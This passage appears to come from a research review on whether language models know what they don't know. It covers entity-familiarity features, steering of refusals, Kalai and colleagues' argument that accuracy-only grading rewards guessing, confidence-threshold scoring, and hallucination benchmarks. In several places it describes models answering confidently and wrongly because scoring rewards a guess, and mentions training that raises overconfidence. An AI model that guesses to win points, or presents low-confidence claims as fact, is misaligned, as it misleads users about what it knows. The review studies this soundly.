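1. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest.
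2. They recorded which features were active at the last token of each name.
3. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction.
4. They took each feature's lowest score across the four kinds of name and kept the feature for which this was highest. A feature that only worked for basketball players would therefore lose to one that worked for all four.

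They excluded features that were active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text. The best features came from the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The feature for unknown names was also active more often on 283 songs released after the model's training data ended.

These examples suggest that the features respond more to whether a name looks familiar than to whether the model knows the answer. A reader can easily guess whom "Michael Joordan" refers to, and a model that knows Jordan's birthplace could still give it. The researchers counted a name as known if the model could answer questions about it. Such names are usually also familiar, so a feature that tracks familiarity would score well in their search.

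### Strengthening the features

To find out whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed the activation directly, a technique called steering:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is a feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. They steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. They then counted refusals on 100 questions about unknown names of each kind.

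Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the model refuse almost every time, and could make it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the feature for known names reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer after steering. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the direction for unknown names. They compared these effects with those of steering along ten random features.

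The features came from the base model, yet they changed refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that training a chat model to decline some questions reuses a recognition signal the base model already had.

Steering also affected recall. Attention heads are the parts of a model that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The heads in Gemma that fetch facts from a name attended more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the feature for unknown names reduced these heads' attention even to known names, while strengthening the feature for known names increased it.

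This makes the refusals harder to interpret. The model might refuse because a signal indicates that it lacks the answer, or because the steering has stopped it from recalling the answer. In the second case, the feature would be part of how the model recalls facts, and the model would refuse because recall failed, without separately judging whether it knows the answer.

When asked "Are you sure you know" a given name, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed its answer only modestly. The feature therefore influenced refusals much more than it influenced the model's answers about its own knowledge.

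The push was also very large, with $\alpha$ about twice the typical length of the activation vector. It may therefore disturb other functions, although the comparison with random features partly controls for this. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, by adding or subtracting a familiarity direction at one layer. Steering one way raised refusals on well-known Polish names from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way lowered refusals on unknown names from 73% to 0%. Brzezinka found the direction by comparing names rather than by testing whether the model knew a particular fact, so this result also concerns familiarity.

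### Refusal as the default

In 2025, researchers traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They broke its activity into features and mapped which features strengthened or suppressed others on a single prompt. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it couldn't find such a person. When they removed the chat format and had it complete a sentence about his sport, it wrote "pickleball".

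Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features by default. Features for unfamiliar names make this group more active. For a well-known name such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress the group, and the model answers "basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not cause a refusal, although a similar experiment on Gemma did, so the account is incomplete.

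The mechanism also misfires. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. It declined to name one by the less famous Josh Batson. Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group even though the model didn't have a correct paper to name. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features enough, the model refused to answer.

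This is the clearest example of a familiar name substituting for knowledge of a fact, but it is only one. The researchers selected cases where their tools gave an understandable result, and they needed strong interventions to produce the effects. They also say it is unclear whether the mechanism does more than make a plausible guess from the name about what the model is likely to know.

### A famous person and an obscure detail

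A signal for familiarity and a signal for knowledge of a particular fact give the same result on most questions. They differ on questions about an obscure detail of someone or something famous, and on easy questions about an obscure name.

| Question | Familiarity signal | Fact-level signal |
|---|---|---|
| Which instrument did Chopin play? | High | High |
| What was the name of Chopin's landlord in a particular year? | High | Low |
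| Which country is a little-known Polish village in, when its name looks Polish? | Low | High |
| Who coached an obscure athlete? | Low | Low |

The landlord question matters most in practice, because a model that relies on familiarity will answer it confidently and wrongly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of a famous bridge. Thousands of texts mention it, but only a few give the year it opened, so fame helps a model learn the name much more than the date. The gap between recognising a name and knowing a date was wider for more prominent subjects.

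*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measured both name recognition and factual accuracy in Bielik, a family of Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Probes on the models' internal activity before they answered separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 at every size. This was true even for the smallest model, which answered none of the questions about famous athletes fully correctly.

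| Model size | 1.5 billion | 4.5 billion | 7 billion | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous athletes described fully correctly | 0 of 42 | 2 of 42 | 10 of 42 | 19 of 42 |
| Famous athletes with the main facts correct | 6 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Recognition was therefore nearly perfect before most of the knowledge was present. The results were inconsistent when the study tried to separate right from wrong answers about the famous athletes alone. The best probe reached 0.93 on the largest model, but the preprint treats that result as suggestive because there were only 42 athletes. Disagreement among five sampled answers gave an AUROC of up to 0.87.

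The models hardly acted on their ability to tell the names apart. In 2,520 sampled answers about mostly obscure or invented athletes, the models refused twice and hedged once.

Cheang and colleagues ran a larger test on famous subjects. On questions about the people with the most Wikipedia views, Llama 3 8B answered 52% correctly, made errors with recall on 14%, and made errors without recall on 34%. Filtering out the 34% with a perfect detector of recall would raise accuracy on the remaining questions to 79%, but every error with recall would remain. Page views alone would be a cruder filter, because all these people are popular, including those about whom the model recalled nothing useful.

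### Holding popularity fixed

The simplest way to control for a subject's popularity is to compare facts about the same subject, as Tamoyan and colleagues did for some of their names. Their probes worked well, but a probe could still rely on the kind of fact being asked about, since some kinds are easier to learn than others. For instance, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* finds that models know the founding years of journals better than the journals' prominence would predict. A probe could learn that pattern without detecting whether the model knows a particular journal's founding year.

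Brzezinka controlled for popularity statistically in a study of 1,200 real Polish names, divided into ten groups by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. The 11-billion-parameter Bielik model's share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least popular group to 68% in the most popular. Qwen3 14B answered 16% correctly even in the most popular group, so public popularity can't explain the difference between the two models.

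The familiarity probe's scores still helped predict errors in both models after Brzezinka controlled for page views and the type of name. The preprint also describes whether familiarity predicts correctness beyond page views as an open question, which is inconsistent with this result. Page views are an imperfect measure of how often a name appears in training text. For researchers' names, Li and Shi found that citation measures explained only about a fifth of the variation in recognition. Controlling for such measures will therefore leave some of the effect of exposure.

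Brzezinka also compared two models before and after further training on Polish text, using the same names and page-view counts. The correlation between the probe's familiarity scores and page views rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. Familiarity thus depends on what a particular model was trained on, which must be true if familiarity is to explain a model's private advantage.

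Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that may reflect more than whether the model recognizes a name. They dropped the questions a Gemma chat model had refused and looked for features that were stronger before wrong answers than before right ones. The best feature separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. But they did not match the subjects by popularity, so the feature may partly reflect how obscure a subject is, since models make more mistakes about obscure subjects.

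A stricter test would change whether the model knows a fact and leave the question as it is. Fu and colleagues came close to this by writing new facts into a model with MEMIT. The model's yes/no judgment then became slightly worse at ranking questions about those facts. If the judgment depended on the model's knowledge of each fact, it should have become better at separating the facts the model had learned from those it hadn't. The judgment did improve when they retrained it alongside a model's knowledge, so a model can learn to use more than the familiarity of a name.

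## Theory and scoring rules: missing self-knowledge or rewarded guessing?

A model with a good estimate of its chances may still answer when the estimate is low. Hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that models present as fact, therefore have two possible explanations. One is missing self-knowledge, meaning that nothing in the model separates the questions it will get wrong from those it will get right. The other is rewarded guessing, meaning that the model could tell them apart, but its developers trained and tested it in ways that favour answering anyway. If guessing is the problem, better incentives should reduce it. A model without a usable signal of its chances would respond to the same incentives by refusing more questions of all kinds, including ones it could have answered.

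Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the best-known case for rewarded guessing. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. The paper begins with an example in which they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They then explain why base models make such errors and why post-training doesn't remove them.

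### Writing true statements and recognising them

The first part of the argument connects generation to classification. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training text and half are plausible false statements picked at random. A base model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

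$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the model's error rate on the test, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing how much of the training text lies above the cutoff with how much of the model's output does.

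The bound follows from the two mistakes a classifier can make. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above the cutoff and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true statement, the model gives that statement too little probability. In a calibrated model, most of the missing probability goes to other rejected statements, nearly all of which are false.

Suppose the training text states the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often. A model has learned 800 of them, and for the other 200 it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364,000 possible false birthdays, so the cutoff is 1 in 364,000. Every date for the 200 people has a probability of 1 in 365,000, just under the cutoff, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 are a fifth of the true half of the test, so the classifier's error rate is 10%.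 The bound is then $2 \times 10\% - 0.3\% = 19.7\%$, and the model writes a false birthday 19.9% of the time.

The model in this example makes errors because it lacks knowledge, but it doesn't lack self-knowledge. For each of those 200 people, it gives no date more than a 1 in 365 chance, so its probabilities show that it doesn't know. The theorem limits how well a model can recognise the right date, which is a judgment like P(True). It doesn't limit how accurate P(IK) can be, because a model can correctly predict that it will fail.

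Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. But pretraining would penalise it for modelling ordinary text poorly. OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), adds that knowing its limits can be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate its chances of being right.

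### Facts that appear once

The size of the floor depends on how often facts appear in the training text. Suppose a text mentions Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of two obscure people once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next birthday mentioned will be one the text hasn't given. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess one it hasn't seen.

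For facts like these, with $N$ training examples and singleton rate sr, Kalai and colleagues show that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, 364 for a birthday. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, because the third term is still large. With 100 million examples the floor is about 18%.

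The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the right answers are random. Real text is full of mistakes, which Kalai and colleagues expect to push error rates higher. A model that has read a misconception many times will not spread its probability over many answers, as it does for an unknown birthday. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is anything the training documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it writes something absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper instead defines errors as falsehoods, but it treats those learned from the text as an extra factor, without a theorem.

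### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to decline questions about unknown birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. They examined ten widely used tests and classed nine as grading this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", but may still score it below an answer that contains falsehoods.

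They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model with a probability $p$ of being right, answering has the expected score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 50% chance of being right should then expect $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 3 = -1$ from answering, whereas plain accuracy scoring gives it $+0.5$ for the same guess. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.)

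| Chance of being right | Accuracy only | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.25 | −0.5 | −2 | −6.5 |
| 50% | +0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule multiplied by $1-t$, which gives $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. The paper also notes that such a rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model knows its true chance of success.

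Consider two models that would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they answered them all. One can tell exactly which 60, and the other can't tell at all. Under accuracy scoring, both answer everything and get 60 points. With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer loses 3 points. The model that can tell answers only its 60 and still gets 60 points. The other would get −60 by answering everything, so it does best to refuse everything and score 0. A penalty for errors therefore reveals a difference in self-knowledge that accuracy scoring doesn't show, but it can't give a model self-knowledge it lacks.

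The mathematics of grading is not in dispute, but the claim that grading causes hallucinations needs evidence about how companies train their models. Developers may train towards test scores, and in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala (2025) says that penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error destroys calibration. But post-training also rewards answers that people like, and people may like confident ones. Some evidence suggests that training contributes to the problem, but doesn't show which reward is responsible. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four small open models and found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9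 points between training on example answers and training on preferences.

### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's main illustration uses SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short, difficult factual questions. The first three columns below come from OpenAI's post. The last two give the average score per question under the threshold rule, calculated from those figures.

| Model | Refused | Right | Wrong | Score, threshold 50% | Score, threshold 75% |
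|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −0.51 | −2.01 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −0.04 | −0.56 |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The newer model refused half the questions, yet its accuracy was only 2 points lower. If it had refused at random, it would have needed to know the answers to about 46% of the questions, nearly twice o4-mini's share, to get 22% right. So it probably refused mainly the questions it would have got wrong, which requires some usable signal of when it would be wrong.

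The comparison can't confirm this, because OpenAI didn't report what the newer model would have answered to the questions it refused. The two models also differ in more than their willingness to refuse, so the table doesn't show that a change in rewards produced the improvement. The newer model was still wrong on more than half the questions it answered, and under either threshold it would have scored higher by refusing all of them.

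### Telling models the rule

If models can usefully estimate their chance of being right and guess only because scoring rewards it, they should refuse more when the prompt states a rule that gives points for refusing. According to Moon, a 2026 version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues tests this with four leading models. A refusal earns $t$ points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, which favours the same choices as the earlier version's rule. The models refused more as the threshold $t$ rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that always refused.

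Moon ran a more detailed test on 12 versions of four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. With a stated threshold of 75%, every version scored below zero. When Moon added one line to the prompt telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain", the average refusal rate rose from 20% to 91%.

However, the models did not follow the scoring rule when the threshold changed. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the refusal rate by −0.8 points. Without the line, the higher threshold made the models refuse less often. In the worst case, a model made inconsistent choices on 40% of the questions, such as refusing a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one, which no fixed estimate of its chances of being right could justify.

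Missing self-knowledge can't be the whole reason, because the models also failed when Moon gave them the estimate. The prompt included the model's own answer, the probability that it was correct, and the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. On a measure of responsiveness where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, the average was 0.037. These small models failed to compare two numbers in the prompt. Neither missing self-knowledge nor rewarded guessing explains this failure, and a scoring rule in the prompt won't help a model that has it.

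Such a model may still have a usable signal, and other software could apply the threshold. Moon converted each model's P(True) into a calibrated probability and let the model answer only when that probability was above the threshold. When the questions used to fit the conversion resembled the test questions, this method beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 50%, but its advantage at 75% was uncertain. When the conversion was fitted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, the method did worse than the prompt at 75%. As in earlier transfer experiments, the level of the estimates did not carry over to new questions.

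Moon also compared the models' refusals with the same number of refusals chosen using P(True). The models' refusals included about 7 more correct answers per 100, which suggests that they did not use all the information in P(True). This is modest evidence, because the comparison was sensitive to how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts.

Other researchers have found that offering a reward for refusing matters more than the size of the reward. *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 70%, compared with 50% when a refusal earns nothing. According to Moon's summary, the models responded far more to the reward for refusing than to the penalty for errors. Moon also describes RiskEval, a test in which changing the stated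 penalty hardly changed how often models refused. Applying a cutoff to the models' stated confidence afterwards did improve their scores.

### Estimates that don't change the effort

A model could respond to a low estimate by refusing, thinking for longer or trying again. Cao and colleagues asked nine models to rate their feeling of knowing before each problem and their confidence afterwards, and measured how long the models reasoned. The ratings predicted accuracy, but the length of the reasoning didn't consistently rise or fall with them. Cao and colleagues conclude that the models have a signal of their accuracy but don't use it to control their effort.

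When Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings determined which problems it retried, the gains came from problems it had been unsure about.

| Confidence after the first attempt | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy, with guided retries |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 42% |
| Medium | 36% | 55% |
| High | 67% | 64% |

Problems with low first scores also have the most room to improve, so extra attempts alone would produce some of this pattern. A fairer comparison is with a method that makes four attempts at every problem and has a model choose among them. That method reached 53.7% on the 1,859 problems, at an average cost of $1.42 per problem. The guided version reached 56.9% with an average of 2.4 attempts, at $0.78 per problem. The ratings therefore seem to have directed extra attempts to problems where they were useful, although each retry also included the model's earlier answers and its reasons for doubting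 them, which could also have helped.

This is stronger evidence that the models have a usable signal than that they fail to use it. A model that expects to fail an impossible problem has no reason to spend longer on it, so constant effort can be sensible. The models also had no option to refuse, so the experiment doesn't show whether they guessed because training had rewarded guesses.

### Steering a model towards refusing

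*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tested whether a model's confidence on a question predicts whether it will decline to answer when given the option. Four models first answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options, and the study measured their confidence. The models then got the same questions again with a fifth option for not answering.

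GPT-4o's confidence affected its refusals about ten times as much as the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, or the question's wording did. It refused about half the time when its confidence was 77%, so it was far from guessing at everything under this prompt. But the prompt encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Choosing the fifth option could therefore also reflect a judgment that none of the listed answers was correct, as with "none of the above" in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment.

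To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. From questions it had answered correctly, they chose 25 where it strongly preferred its answer to the refusal option and 25 where the preference was weak. The difference in its internal activity between the two sets gave them a direction to add or subtract while Gemma read new questions. Gemma refused 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The push was at most 6% of the typical length of the activation vector, far smaller than the one Ferrando and colleagues needed to make a smaller Gemma refuse.

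The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift of confidence from the refusal option to the real answers. But they defined the direction by the gap between those two, so it may represent answering versus refusing rather than confidence in general. Moving probability from the refusal option to the answers also reduces refusals almost by definition. The experiment shows that a small internal change can control refusals, but it is weaker evidence that the change acts on the model's estimate of being right.

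Acting on confidence helps only if the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and on this point the two models differed.

| | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of confidence | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy when answering nearly everything | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Share of questions answered when refusing often | 43.4% | 33.5% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 69.1% | 59.2% |

The Gemma figures come from the two extremes of steering, and the GPT-4o figures come from the versions with and without the refusal option. Refusing most questions raised accuracy by only about 5 points in both models. The small gain is unsurprising for Gemma, because its confidence contained little information about whether its answers were correct. A probe on its internal activity predicted correctness no better, with an AUROC of 0.59, so Gemma mostly lacked self-knowledge on these questions.

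GPT-4o had a much better signal of whether its answers were correct. If the scores of its right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 would let it answer its most confident 43% of questions with about 94% accuracy, but its actual accuracy was 69%. The 94% is only a rough estimate, because the AUROC came from a separate set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions and adding the refusal option changed which answer GPT-4o preferred on about a fifth of the questions. Still, GPT-4o appears to have had considerable information about its own correctness that its refusals didn't reflect.

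In the last part of the study, the prompt told the models to refuse below a stated confidence threshold $T$, from 0 to 100%. If $C$ is GPT-4o's confidence in percent, it refused half the time when the threshold was roughly

$$T = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T = C$. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it refused half the time at a threshold of only 46%. It responded clearly to the threshold, unlike Moon's small models, but was strongly biased towards refusing. Gemma hardly refused at all with the same prompt, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and chose the one that produced the most refusals at the highest threshold. Whether a model appears to use its confidence therefore depends partly on the prompt's wording, as Moon also found.

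### Errors that come back the same

A system could catch some guesses, such as DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays, by asking the model again and comparing its answers. This method can't catch an error that the model repeats. The MIT Jameel Clinic points out that repeating a prompt measures a model's self-confidence, and that even a very strong model can be confidently wrong. A model's default refusal doesn't prevent such errors either if a famous name suppresses it, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

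Kalai and colleagues give an example of a model that lacks a method rather than a fact. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells out the word, counts correctly. Penalising wrong answers might have led DeepSeek-V3 to decline, but only if it had some internal signal that it counts letters badly.

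Errors also accumulate in conversations. HalluHard starts from 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, many on obscure details. A second model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, and the tested model has to support its factual claims with citations. For everything except programming, another model splits the answers into separate claims and looks up the cited sources, including their full text. The hallucination rate is

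$$H = \frac{\text{claims with a wrong reference or unsupported content}}{\text{claims extracted that can be checked}}$$

Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate above 30% with web search and above 60% without it. Rates rose in later turns, as early mistakes carried over. Turning on reasoning lowered the rates, but more reasoning effort didn't always lower them further. The automatic judge agreed with human markers on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of the content in a check of more than 120 claims, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

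Such a rate measures how often claims fail but not why. Suppose a model makes ten claims and three are unsupported, a rate of 30%. If it were allowed to withdraw claims and dropped three it doubted, two of them unsupported, its rate would fall to one in seven, or 14%. A model that dropped claims at random would stay near 30% on average. Only the first model has a usable signal of which claims are unsupported, but the rate can't distinguish the two without a confidence for each claim or a chance to withdraw some. Requiring citations adds to the difficulty, because a true claim counts as a hallucination if it is attached to the wrong paper or the judge can't find its source. Fan and colleagues define hallucination as lack of support in a source, whereas Kalai and colleagues define it as falsehood.

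Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, released in October 2026, comes closer to ordinary use of chatbots. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its first report covers 22 questions on matters such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated rules as current, or gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent.

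The report's subtitle refers to a "confidence problem", but none of its five criteria compares a chatbot's confidence with its accuracy. One covers whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty, and another whether its answers stay the same. The findings illustrate two different problems. When a chatbot changes its answer from one day to the next, asking the same question repeatedly can reveal this sign of uncertainty. Repeated questions don't help if it gives last year's rule every day, and nothing it learned before the rule changed could show that the rule is now wrong. At best, it could learn that such rules change often and check them.

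### Which errors better incentives could remove

Both explanations can be true of the same model. Cheang and colleagues separated two kinds of error and found that Llama 3 8B could learn to refuse most questions on which it was only guessing, as with an unknown birthday, but not those on which it recalled something wrong. Rewarded guessing is a plausible explanation for the first kind of error, and missing self-knowledge for the second.

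Their counts also show the limits of what a scoring rule could do. Suppose a better incentive made Llama refuse every question on which it had guessed wrongly, and no others. That would leave 4,912 answers, 3,506 correct and 1,406 wrong, and raise its accuracy from 29% to 71%. If it couldn't tell the remaining errors from the correct answers, its honest confidence would be 71% for each answer, and no penalty would remove the errors while keeping the correct answers. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it should answer all 4,912 questions and would still make 1,406 errors. With a threshold of 75%, it should refuse them all and would lose 3,506 correct answers.

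To tell missing self-knowledge from rewarded guessing, researchers need to know how a model would have answered the questions it refuses. OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison lacks this information. They could get it by first making a model answer every question, and then training two copies of it on the same material. One copy would earn points for accuracy alone, and the other would lose points for wrong answers. If rewarded guessing was the problem, the second copy should refuse mainly questions that the original got wrong. If the model had no usable signal, the second copy should be equally likely to refuse questions the original got right and questions it got wrong.

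Training can also create a new signal, as the experiments on trained confidence showed, so the researcher would need to test the original model too, for instance with a probe on its activity. Cheang and colleagues' probes could already separate guesses from correct answers in the original Llama, so the information the trained model relied on to refuse guesses was largely present before training.

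How a model is trained on the threshold also seems to matter. Moon describes earlier work in which a single model trained on different stated penalties responded to them only weakly, while separate models trained for one penalty each did better than an external cutoff when the penalty was high. Similarly, when Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model at two thresholds, its decisions didn't follow other thresholds consistently. After training at four, it answered less as the threshold rose, but still often disagreed with the rule it had been trained on. A developer who wants a cautious model may therefore do better to train it for one fixed level of caution than to rely on a threshold in the prompt.
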